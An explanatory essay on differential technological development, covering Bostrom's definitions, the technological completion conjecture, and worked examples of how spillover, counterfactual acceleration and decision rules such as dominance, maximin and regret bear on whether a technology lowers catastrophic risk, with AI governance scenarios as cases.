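# Differentially safety-advancing technologies and how to tell whether a technology does more good than harm

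## What is a differentially safety-advancing technology?

A technology is differentially safety-advancing if its earlier arrival lowers total catastrophic risk, after counting the risks it adds or brings forward. Catastrophic risk is the chance of events that would kill a large part of humanity or cripple civilisation. Its extreme form, existential risk, is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses plausibly qualifies, while a method for making a virus spread more easily plausibly has the opposite effect. Many technologies are harder to classify because they are dual-use, meaning that they can be used to protect or to harm.

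The corresponding strategy, differential technological development, is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, but the practice may be very old. In China's Warring States period, the Mohists, followers of the thinker Mo Zi, tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that this may be the earliest attempt to advance some technologies in order to counter others.

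### Bostrom's definition and its rewording

Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, because the world has many independent powers and limited means of monitoring them. An imperfect ban is good enough for some hazards, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the hazard is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

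Bostrom gave a reworded version in 2019, which Nielsen (2024) presents alongside the original in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. In the 2019 version, Bostrom calls for slowing "dangerous and harmful technologies, especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies".

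The rewording makes three small but important changes. It replaces "implementation" with "development", which puts the emphasis on research, before anyone has a product to deploy. It uses existential risk to set priorities for both which technologies to slow and which to accelerate, whereas in 2002 Bostrom had set priorities only among those to accelerate, and by the looser standard of "hazards". It also adds nature as a source of danger, so a system for deflecting asteroids gets priority even though no other technology creates the threat it removes. The rewording is older than 2019. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the same sentence with a page reference.

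Neither version includes a way to tell which technologies are dangerous and which are beneficial, and Nielsen thinks this is a serious gap. He reports that well-informed people classify the same technology in opposite ways, and each side finds its answer obvious. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are defensive because they could strengthen human thinking, while others think companies or governments could use them to dominate individuals. Bostrom's own 2002 list also has disputable entries. It includes surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which Nielsen suspects few people would now put on such a list.

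I would not take this, as a reader might, for a refutation.

 

Nielsen grants that for technologies already in use, such as flame-retardant building materials, it is often reasonably clear whether they are differentially safety-advancing. The long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge. Bostrom supplied an aim but not a test for telling which technologies serve it.

### The technological completion conjecture

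An old objection to steering technology is that whatever people can invent, somebody will invent. Bostrom (2009) stated a strong form of this idea in *The Future of Humanity* and called it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, and does not specify which devices will provide them. On this view, neglecting a line of research does not permanently prevent people from gaining the capability it would have produced. Either researchers reach it by an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding improve until the neglected route takes very little effort.

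Bostrom does not treat the conjecture as true by definition. It would be false if some physically possible capability were too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or if some capability depended on a technology that people could develop but never do, even as scientific research continues.

Sandberg concedes that the conjecture fails if taken strictly. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while any civilisation has finite matter and time, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting because he cares about whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability once somebody wanted it. His examples include Leonardo's airscrew, which anticipated the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991.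 His examples all succeeded, so they illustrate the conjecture without testing it; a test would also have to count the feasible ideas that nobody took up. Sandberg's better argument is that if many independent actors can each go ahead with a project, and their judgements of it vary, the chance that at least one of them proceeds approaches certainty as their number grows.

If the conjecture is roughly right, the eventual list of capabilities is fixed, but the dates are not. The introductory compilation *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's reply to the fatalist, from his 2014 book, that it also matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". Suppose, for example, that engineered pathogens become easy to make in 2040 and a broad defence against them arrives in 2055, leaving the world exposed for fifteen years. Bringing the defence forward or delaying the pathogens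 by five years would remove a third of that exposure, even though both technologies were coming anyway.

Sandberg gives a historical example. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he believes that developing vaccines first would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. This is plausible, since records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549 and the practice may be centuries older. But inventing the technique earlier would have helped only if someone had also carried it to the people who needed it.

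People also tend to apply fatalism about research only to funding cuts. *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's observation that scientists call it futile to cut a field's funding because others will do the work regardless, yet almost nobody makes this argument when a government proposes to increase the funding. If funding doesn't affect when a technology arrives, increasing it is as futile as cutting it.

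The conjecture does leave one hard case. If some destructive capability has no feasible defence, ever, then reordering can only postpone the danger.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandberg sorts risk-reducing technologies into three kinds. *Safety technologies* modify a dangerous technology so that it does less harm. His example is carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide that a fossil fuel power station would otherwise release into the air. *Defensive technologies* leave the dangerous technology as it is and protect people from it. A seat belt doesn't slow the car, but it makes the passenger more likely to survive a crash. *Substitute technologies* deliver the same benefit as the dangerous technology with less risk, as when manufacturers replaced the chemicals in refrigerators that deplete the ozone layer.

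The border between safety and defence is blurry. A seat belt is part of the car, so one could equally say that it makes the car itself safer. Sandberg calls it defensive because it does not change the car's basic technology.

Classifying technologies as safety, defensive or substitute technologies helps show whose cooperation each one needs. A safety technology works only if the operator of the dangerous technology installs it and uses it properly. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The American armed forces resented these locks, and installation lagged for many years after it was ordered. Potential victims can often adopt a defensive technology without asking anyone. This is part of the appeal of "d/acc", a programme of defence-first acceleration later proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.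 Users of an existing technology will switch to a substitute only if they are persuaded to or a regulator pushes them.

Classifying a technology as "defensive" does not establish that it lowers risk overall. Nielsen points out that even vaccines can help an attacker if a state withholds them from a population or develops them as part of a biological warfare strategy. He still thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, but that is a judgement about their effects in the world.

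### Wider and narrower versions

Bostrom's principle covers only technology in the narrow sense, and other writers soon extended it. Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, traces the first extension to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argued that a good outcome from advanced AI also depends on first solving certain philosophical problems in decision theory and value theory, and the solutions would not normally count as technologies. They used the term *differential intellectual progress* to mean giving risk-reducing intellectual progress priority over the risk-increasing kind. Brian Tomasik used the same term to suggest, tentatively, that the social sciences and a cosmopolitan outlook should advance faster relative to technology as a whole. Bostrom's original concept doesn't cover that suggestion because it only compares technologies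 with one another.

Aird then introduces a broader concept, *differential progress*, which he defines as "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments". A development is any fairly lasting change, good or bad, so the spread of democracy or a decline in nationalism might count. Differential technological development is a subset of differential intellectual progress, which is a subset of differential progress. Aird says that his examples illustrate the concept and that he does not know which of them reduce risk. He lists economic growth as both risk-reducing and risk-increasing because its effects are disputed.

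A more recent version is closer to something a funding agency could use. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed article in *Science and Public Policy*, proposes managing technologies as a portfolio and using the interactions between them to reduce specific risks. Its model is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to replace dirtier ones. It would extend this approach to synthetic biology and AI by delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and giving preference to safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development*, had presented the idea under a name much closer to Bostrom's.

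Sandbrink et al. attach two conditions. People must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's impacts, and they must be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. Their analysis suggests that both are "sometimes viable", so each technology has to be judged on its own facts.

### Beneficial, better balanced, or lower in total risk

When people in this field praise a technology, they may mean that it is beneficial, that it improves the ratio of safety to danger, or that it lowers total risk. People conflate these claims, even though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

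A technology can be beneficial without affecting catastrophic risk. Aird gives the example of bednets, which plausibly do good by preventing infant deaths, whatever their effect on the risks facing humanity. Conversely, slowing down a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve people's lives might reduce risk and still be a bad decision.

A technology can improve the ratio of stopped attacks to successful ones and still increase the number that succeed. For example, if attackers mount ten attacks a year and defenders stop half, five succeed. A new technology might let defenders stop four in five attacks but also make attacking so easy that the number of attempts rises to forty. Defenders would then stop four attacks for every one that succeeds, up from one, but eight would succeed instead of five. A different technology might only make attacks harder to mount, reducing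 the original ten attempts to four. If defenders still stopped half, the ratio would stay the same, but only two attacks would succeed.

Definitions based on priority, such as Muehlhauser and Salamon's, can easily cause this confusion because they compare one kind of progress with another. Aird writes that differential progress always reduces net risk in expectation. That is true only if someone has already sorted the developments correctly by their net effect, which is the hard part.

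"Total" also means across all risks. Risk-sensitive innovation targets specific risks, and a technology can reduce the risk it was built to address while increasing another. For example, closer surveillance of laboratories might make an engineered pandemic less likely but also give a future tyrant a useful tool.

From here on, the claim under test is that a technology's earlier arrival lowers total risk. If the completion conjecture is even roughly right, the technology will arrive eventually, so the relevant comparison is with a world in which it arrives later. An advocate therefore doesn't have to show that the technology is harmless, or that humanity is better off for having it at all, but must say how much sooner a given piece of work makes it arrive (the work's counterfactual acceleration) and what other technologies the same work brings forward.

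## How is a technology's net effect on risk worked out?

The analysis starts with a single possible world, in which the analyst knows when each hazardous technology will arrive and who is working on what. Comparing several possible worlds is harder, and there is little point in trying it until the calculation works for one.

### The entries

If a project hastened the arrival of a hypothetical device that detects any new virus in a blood sample, the project's net effect on risk would have four components.

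- Protection gained: the outbreaks that doctors catch early in the period when, without the project, there would have been no device.
- Harm from the device itself, through misuse or accident. Someone designing a pathogen could use it to check whether the pathogen escapes detection.
- Capability spillover. The chemistry behind the device might also help people who build viruses.
- People and money drawn from other work. This is a cost if the project hires its virologists away from vaccine research, and a benefit if it hires them away from something dangerous.

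Counterfactual acceleration, or how much sooner the technology arrives because of the project, then scales all four. If another company would have launched the same device six months later, the project adds only six months of protection and six months of misuse.

If the discount is the same for every entry, it changes the size of the total but not its sign, but the discount often varies. For example, if rivals were six months from launching the device but nobody else was within five years of the chemistry, the project gets credit for half a year of protection and blame for five years of spillover. An advocate who says that others would soon have made the hazardous discovery anyway should therefore also say whether they would soon have made the protective one.

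### A preparation shortfall

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a hazardous technology will arrive in month 20. Handling it safely takes 24 units of preparation (trained staff, tested procedures, working safeguards), and the world produces one unit a month. By month 20 the world will have 20 units, 4 fewer than it needs.

A safety project now adds 2 units, but some of what it learns also helps the hazard's developers.

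| Months by which the project advances the hazard | Hazard arrives in month | Preparation by then | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 + 2 = 21 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 + 2 = 19 | 5 |

The project helps if it makes the hazard arrive one month sooner, breaks even at two months, and does harm at three, even though it aimed only at safety. In general, if the project adds *s* units of preparation, the world prepares at *r* units a month, and the hazard arrives *a* months sooner, the shortfall in preparation changes by *ra* − *s*. The project breaks even when *a* = *s*/*r*.

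The calculation can also account for people drawn from other work. If the project's staff would have produced 1 unit in their old jobs, the project adds only 1 unit on net, and it breaks even at one month of spillover instead of two. If it hired them from the hazard's developers and their departure delays the hazard by a month, the project does net harm only if spillover exceeds three months.

The risk from a shortfall depends on how much danger each missing unit adds. If each adds the same amount, reducing the shortfall from 4 to 3 lowers the risk. But if safe handling is all or nothing, so that 23 units protect no better than 10, that reduction makes no difference.

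### Why a good ratio does not settle the total

Researchers sometimes defend dual-use work by saying it advances safety more than it advances the hazard. Suppose the hazard takes 20 units of development and its developers complete one a month. A project that adds 2 units of preparation and 1 unit of development has a ratio of two to one. It brings the hazard forward by one month and reduces the shortfall in preparation to 3 units.

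If the project stays the same but the preparation field grows over time, the field might still produce 20 units by month 20, but with 3 of them in the final month. Losing that month then removes 3 units, and the project adds only 2. The shortfall rises to 5, although the ratio is still two to one. The ratio leaves out how much preparation the world would have done in the lost time.

The loss from a hazard arriving a month earlier also depends on why preparation speeds up. If the field is recruiting more people every year, it loses its busiest month. If preparation speeds up because the hazard is close and there are prototypes to study, the busy period also comes earlier, and the world loses one of the slower months before it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) mentions both mechanisms in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people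 intend. The number of researchers is growing, and their work becomes more relevant as they gain confidence that the techniques they study are the ones superintelligence will use.

Soares makes a harsher case against ratios in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Work that brings AGI forward by two years then makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 of the divisible person-years.

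Commenters on the note raised two good objections. The first is that its examples of slow, sequential progress come from mathematics and theory, while engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the pace of technology in wartime suggests. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve, even in principle. The second objection is that building AGI may also have a sequential part and a divisible part, and spillover that helps only with the divisible part may hardly change when AGI is built.

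I think the toy model proves that there can be a loss even when the ratio is huge. It can't show that alignment is such a case, because the result depends on the assumption that the longest piece takes 25 years. If that piece took 15 years, there would still be ample time for it after losing two years.

### Forethought's test for spillover

Spillover matters most when both the hazard and the protective technology are AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a test for these cases in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The test compares the expected benefit of having an application earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if nobody had pursued the application and advanced AI had come later. In the invented example, the benefit is the project's 2 units, and the lost preparation is the units lost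 when the hazard comes early.

The second quantity covers anything that changes with time, including research, laws, and relations between states. It could be negative. If governments were growing more hostile to one another every year, a technology that arrived earlier might arrive under better conditions.

Automated negotiation tools, which would help companies or countries find agreements they all prefer to racing, are peripheral to AI research. Forethought sees only two ways they could affect when advanced AI arrives. They might speed it up by adding to the general excitement and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. Forethought expects these effects to partly offset each other and the net effect to be very small. The decision then rests on the tools' other effects, some of which are harmful. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential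 Security* (2025) warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

Automated research scores differently because a system that can plan experiments, write code and interpret results for safety researchers may be able to do the same for people building more powerful AI. This spillover could be large, but so could the benefit. Forethought argues that automating alignment research early enough might let safety techniques keep up with increasingly complex systems. It doesn't estimate the size of the benefit or the spillover, so we can't use the test to determine which is larger.

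Forethought adds that, however strongly someone objects to bringing advanced AI forward, an application will probably be worth it in some circumstances. This leaves open whether those are the circumstances we are in. One commenter on Soares's note went further and argued that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of future AI developers, often far outweigh the effect on timing. The commenter rightly asked Soares how large he thought the timing effect was, since neither side can work out the net effect without an estimate of it.

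### How much sooner?

Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key AI application forward by decades. For obviously profitable or fashionable applications, the possible speed-up may be only weeks or a few months. It may be many months or even years for applications with weak market incentives or ones that few people have thought of.

Several things can reduce the gain. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or a donor may fund work that a company would otherwise have paid for. Automation may later make the same work very easy to repeat. A change in the underlying technology may also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought therefore favours work that depends on human input or on experiments limited by the speed of biological processes, because automation will probably reach it later.

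Bringing a defence forward slightly can still be valuable if it then arrives before its hazard instead of just after. Once the defence is set to arrive first, bringing it forward further adds much less.

Counting a technology's harm also means asking how much of it would have happened without the work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, partly by arguing that others would have done it anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects that AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small step now can bring catastrophe "significantly earlier".

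If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, a one-time gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every six months and a discovery raises it by 10% at once, each later milestone arrives about 25 days sooner, whether it was one year away or ten. The gap in capability widens over time, but the time saved grows only if the discovery also raises the rate of growth, such as by attracting investment that would not otherwise have come.

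Conjecture also argues, more soundly, that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher dismisses their own as negligible. If thirty projects each bring a hazard forward by one day, together they bring it forward by a month. Each project should therefore count the acceleration it causes, however small, when working out its net effect on risk.

### Which entries are estimates and which are guesses?

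The people running a project can count its spending and staff, and can ask recruits what they would otherwise have been doing. They can often estimate how much protection the technology would provide if it resembles one already in use. Harm from misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on what attackers will think of. They can usually only guess how many months the project brings a hazard forward and how much risk each missing unit of preparation adds.

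McAleese's paper shows how much can depend on such guesses. He asks whether delaying superintelligence by a year would lower total existential risk. His break-even rule is that delay helps if another year of alignment research removes more risk than the year of waiting adds from other sources. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that research would take about 50 years to bring this close to zero, so each year of research would remove about one percentage point of risk.

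McAleese compares this with estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other ongoing dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 300 times less than the research removes. If these were the only other risks, delay would clearly be better. But engineered pandemics and other hazards from future technology come to about 8% over the century, compared with Ord's 10% for AI, so McAleese concludes that delay could be better or worse overall.

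However, his own rule requires yearly figures. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, and the comparison still favors delay by about twelve to one. If most of that danger falls within a single decade, the figure is closer to 0.8 points a year, and the two sides are nearly equal. McAleese says his guesses need only be right to within a factor of ten, because the risks differ by much more than that. This is true of the standing dangers but not of the technological ones, where an error of that size can reverse the answer.

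He also leaves out capability spillover, because he treats alignment research as unlikely to backfire. How much spillover occurs in practice has to be measured.

When nobody can estimate the acceleration, an analyst can work backwards from the break-even point. In the invented example, the project does net harm only if it advances the hazard by more than two months. Specialists who can't estimate the acceleration may still be able to judge whether it could plausibly be that large. They might confidently rule it out for a negotiation tool but disagree about automated research. Nielsen recommends that independent assessors from diverse backgrounds regularly re-evaluate judgements of this kind.

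## What makes a technology good in every possible world?

The virus detector's net effect depended on facts such as how soon a rival would launch the same device. If those facts were different, the project might raise risk instead of lowering it. Funders usually have to choose before they know the facts, so they need to compare projects across several possible worlds, or ways the future might turn out.

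Suppose only two things matter: whether a hazardous technology advances slowly or fast, and whether its developers coordinate or race. A funder can afford one of two projects. Technology P is a stock of protective equipment, which would help a little in almost any scenario. Technology Q is a system for sharing what developers learn about the hazard. Developers would use it to fix faults if they were coordinating, but to copy one another's advances if they were racing.

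The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each option subtracts from total catastrophic risk. These are net effects, so a negative figure means the technology adds more risk than it removes. The average treats the four worlds as equally likely.

| Option | Slow, coordinated | Slow, racing | Fast, coordinated | Fast, racing | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
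| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1.25 | −1 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

### What dominance settles

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. P dominates doing nothing, so it lowers expected risk whatever probabilities the funder gives the four worlds. People who disagree about the chance of a race can therefore still agree that P is better than nothing. Q does not dominate doing nothing because it adds a point of risk in both racing worlds.

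However, neither technology dominates the other. If the world turns out to be slow and coordinated, choosing P leaves 3 points of risk that Q would have removed. A technology that is good in every world is better than inaction in each one, but it may not be the best use of the money.

The argument also assumes that the funder's choice doesn't affect which world comes about. Suppose racing worlds carry 10 percentage points more risk than coordinated ones, and news of the stockpile makes a race 15 percentage points more likely. That adds 1.5 points of risk, more than P removes in any world. To apply the standard properly, an analyst has to define each world by facts that the technology doesn't change, including how developers would react to it. P would then increase risk on balance in the worlds where the stockpile provokes a race, so it would no longer dominate doing nothing.

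### Choosing between P and Q

The funder calculates expected value by multiplying each effect by the probability of its world and adding the results. With equal probabilities, Q removes 1.25 points on average and P removes 0.875, so a funder who maximises expected value chooses Q. A funder who follows maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst case. At worst, P removes half a point and Q adds one, so this funder chooses P.

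Regret is the gap between an option's result in a given world and the best available option's result there. P's largest regret is 3 points, in the slow, coordinated world. Q's largest regret is 2 points, in the slow, racing world, where Q adds a point and P would have removed one. A funder who wants the smallest maximum regret therefore chooses Q.

The equal probabilities were only an assumption. If slow and fast progress are equally likely and the probability of coordination is *c*, P removes 0.75 + 0.25*c* points on average and Q removes 4.5*c* − 1. Q does better than P when *c* is above about 41%, and is worse than doing nothing when *c* is below about 22%. Two advisers who put the chance of coordination at 50% and 80% can therefore agree on Q without settling their disagreement. If their estimates were 30% and 50%, the first adviser would prefer P and the second Q.

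The figures in the table are changes in the chance of a catastrophe, and the overall chance is the average across the worlds, weighted by their probabilities. If the worlds are equally likely, choosing P over Q, as maximin requires, makes a catastrophe more likely. Maximin would favour P even if Q lowered the chance by 40 points in each coordinated world. Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the worlds, which is a better argument for maximin, or for minimising regret, than the claim that maximin is the most cautious standard.

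One difficulty with minimising regret is that the choice can depend on an option nobody would take. Suppose a third technology removes 3 points in the fast, racing world, has no effect in the slow, racing one, and adds 3 points in each coordinated world. Its largest regret is 7, so it would not be chosen. But Q now falls 4 points short of the best option in the fast, racing world, so P, whose largest regret is still 3, replaces Q as the choice.

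### Robust decision making

Planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a different approach for decisions whose effects last for decades. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recommend looking for a robust strategy under "deep uncertainty", when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. A robust strategy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures.

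They measure performance by regret, a concept from the statistician L. J. Savage, but they don't simply adopt his rule of minimising the largest regret. They point out that a participant can manipulate that rule by lying about how much weight he gives each future, and that improbable disasters can influence the result too much. They consider a strategy robust if its regret is small in many futures and by the standards of people with different values.

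P is good in every world but might not be robust in this sense. A funder who can accept a regret of up to 2 points will consider Q robust and P not, because P falls 3 points short in the slow, coordinated world. A funder who will not accept any increase in risk will conclude the opposite. Someone who thinks adding a point of risk is twice as bad as failing to remove one will rank P higher on average, because that weighting lowers Q's average to 0.75, below P's.

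Lempert and colleagues also describe relative regret, which divides the shortfall by what the best option would have achieved. Missing out on $100 matters more to most people when the best return was $200 than when it was $1,000,000. P's largest relative regret is 0.75 and Q's is 3, so this measure favors P. Ordinary regret seems more suitable here, since removing a percentage point of catastrophic risk is worth as much in one world as in another. But an analyst who reports only one measure makes the choice for the funder without saying so.

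To apply the method, analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, someone proposes a strategy, and a computer searches for scenarios in which it fails. The analysts then revise the strategy and search again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as stress-testing and contrasts it with using computers to make better predictions. If the analysts use probabilities at all, they ask how different these would have to be to change the conclusion, which is how the 41% threshold works.

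For P, the computer would search for a fifth world in which the stockpile does harm. The 2003 book advises analysts to include doubtful scenarios at first, because leaving out an important one is a worse mistake than including an impossible one. This is sensible, but the computer can search only the kinds of future that somebody has programmed it to generate.

### Defensive technology in four AI scenarios

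*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. *Light-Touch* resembles the situation in 2025, with companies in charge and little government intervention. In *Threat of Sabotage*, AI development is slow because countries threaten to sabotage their rivals' projects. The agenda rates four kinds of risk in each scenario.

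| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in of bad values or regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are MIRI's judgements, and MIRI favours the Halt, but they help explain why Barnett and Scher discuss d/acc, Buterin's defence-first programme, as a hope for the Light-Touch scenario. Misuse is rated a high risk only in that scenario, because powerful AI eventually reaches many people, including terrorists. Where governments keep dangerous capabilities from such people, defensive technology would have fewer of these attacks to stop.

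Barnett and Scher doubt that it would be enough even in Light-Touch. Threats of retaliation don't deter attackers who are willing to die, so defenders would need something that works against every weapon of mass destruction. Barnett and Scher expect some weapons, particularly biological ones, to remain much easier to use than to defend against. They suggest that strong controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies would improve the odds, but these would probably require much more government involvement, which would make the world less "light-touch".

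They object to relying on defensive technology, but they grant that accelerating it may avoid some risks. It could therefore still resemble P, with a modest benefit in each world and no prospect of solving the whole problem in any. Showing that a technology is insufficient does not show that its earlier arrival raises risk.

Security for AI developers is more like Q. In Light-Touch, Barnett and Scher want strong security so that foreign states cannot steal AI models. But the Threat of Sabotage scenario depends on security that stops terrorists from getting the technology while still allowing countries to see and sabotage one another's projects. A technology that made these projects impenetrable would prevent theft in the first scenario but remove the threat that keeps development slow in the second. Whether it does more good than harm depends on which scenario occurs and on whether a balance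 of sabotage threats would be stable, which Barnett and Scher consider unclear.

The problem also arises outside AI. Nielsen gives the example of a nuclear force that can survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate. Whether it is mainly offensive or defensive may depend on its owner's institutions, doctrine on the use of force, and relations with other countries.

### Spreading work across worlds

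A funder who cannot tell which world is coming can split the money between technologies. If the effects of P and Q are proportional to spending, putting two-thirds of the money into P and one-third into Q removes 2 points of risk in the slow, coordinated world, 0.33 in the slow, racing one and 1.67 in the fast, coordinated one. In the fast, racing world, the two effects cancel out. This mixture still dominates doing nothing, and it removes 1 point on average, compared with 0.875 for P alone.

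Putting more than a third into Q would raise risk in the fast, racing world. A funder who cares most about regret might do it anyway, because putting 60% in Q lowers the largest regret to 1.2 points, well below that of either technology alone. However, that mixture adds a little risk in both racing worlds.

The AI company Anthropic took a similar approach early on to a different uncertainty, how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides possible worlds into three kinds. In optimistic worlds, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate worlds, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic worlds, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

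The company planned to work both on making AI systems safer and on finding out how safe they are. Safety techniques were likely to matter most in the intermediate worlds. In the pessimistic worlds they would fail, which would be evidence that the problem was insoluble. Research into how safe the systems are would be useful in all three kinds of world. It could show that the systems were safe in the optimistic worlds, keep the risk low in the intermediate ones, and persuade other people to stop in the pessimistic ones.

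This is a good example of work whose purpose depends on which world we are in. One weakness, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until someone builds a very powerful system. The evaluations might then be reassuring in the worlds where people most need a warning.

The division into three kinds of world also leaves out whether developers are racing. Anthropic argued that serious safety research requires large models near the frontier, and accepted that it must try not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology in the process. A set of projects can cover every level of difficulty and still do harm in worlds where developers are racing. Checking for this would require adding racing as a second dimension and working out the spillover for each combination of difficulty and racing.

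Funders should judge the portfolio that the whole field holds, not just their own. If other funders have already paid for all the useful protective equipment, a newcomer who splits money between P and Q adds little by buying more of P.

### When reasons point both ways

So far the funder could fill in the table, though only roughly. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what happens when people have no good way to fill it in.

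Greaves first sets aside a kind of ignorance that she considers harmless. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and so alters the rest of history. The actual effects are unlikely to cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, where the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. But they cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does.

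What she calls complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when there are some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would be systematically better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is insecticide-treated bednets. Saving children from malaria also affects the size of the population, and the effects of that on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so one can't assume that they cancel out.

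The same is true of many dual-use technologies. For example, the evidence that surveillance would prevent attacks has little in common with the evidence that it would help a tyrant.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. Suppose the evidence allows any probability of coordination between 30% and 60%. P is better than Q at 30% but worse at 60%. Greaves considers three rules for this situation.

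- The liberal rule permits an option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. The funder may choose either P or Q.
- The restrictive rule permits an option only if no other option is better at any probability in the range. The funder may choose neither, and faces a dilemma.
- On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether P is permissible, and the same goes for Q. Greaves thinks this comes closest to explaining why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

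Doing nothing is impermissible under all three, since P is better at every probability. Dominance is most useful here because it can rule out inaction even for a funder who has no idea how to choose between the alternatives.

Greaves is unsure how much of a problem complex cluelessness is. A sceptic can reply that a rational person settles on some probabilities and acts on them. She also observes that many decisions have the same structure, from a government's decision to go to war to a person's decision to give up caffeine. Most people make these choices somewhat arbitrarily, and it doesn't bother them much. So either those who worry about the long-term effects of their donations worry too much, or something other than conflicting reasons explains their discomfort.

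### Worlds that nobody has listed

Even a wide range of probabilities covers only the worlds in the table. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that many relevant futures have never occurred to anyone, and that this is a deeper problem than uncertainty about the ones we have thought of.

Suppose that unlisted worlds have a tenth of the total probability and the four worlds in the table share the rest equally. P then still lowers expected risk unless it adds more than about 8 points, on average, across the unlisted worlds. That seems large for a technology that changes risk by at most 1 point in any listed world. But if the unlisted worlds have half the probability, P raises expected risk if it adds more than 0.875 points, on average, across them.

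DiGiovanni would object to the assumption that we can learn much about the other worlds from the listed ones. People don't think of possibilities at random, and they may be more likely to notice those they find interesting. The possibilities they notice are also too coarse to evaluate. For instance, "developers are racing" covers an enormous number of histories.

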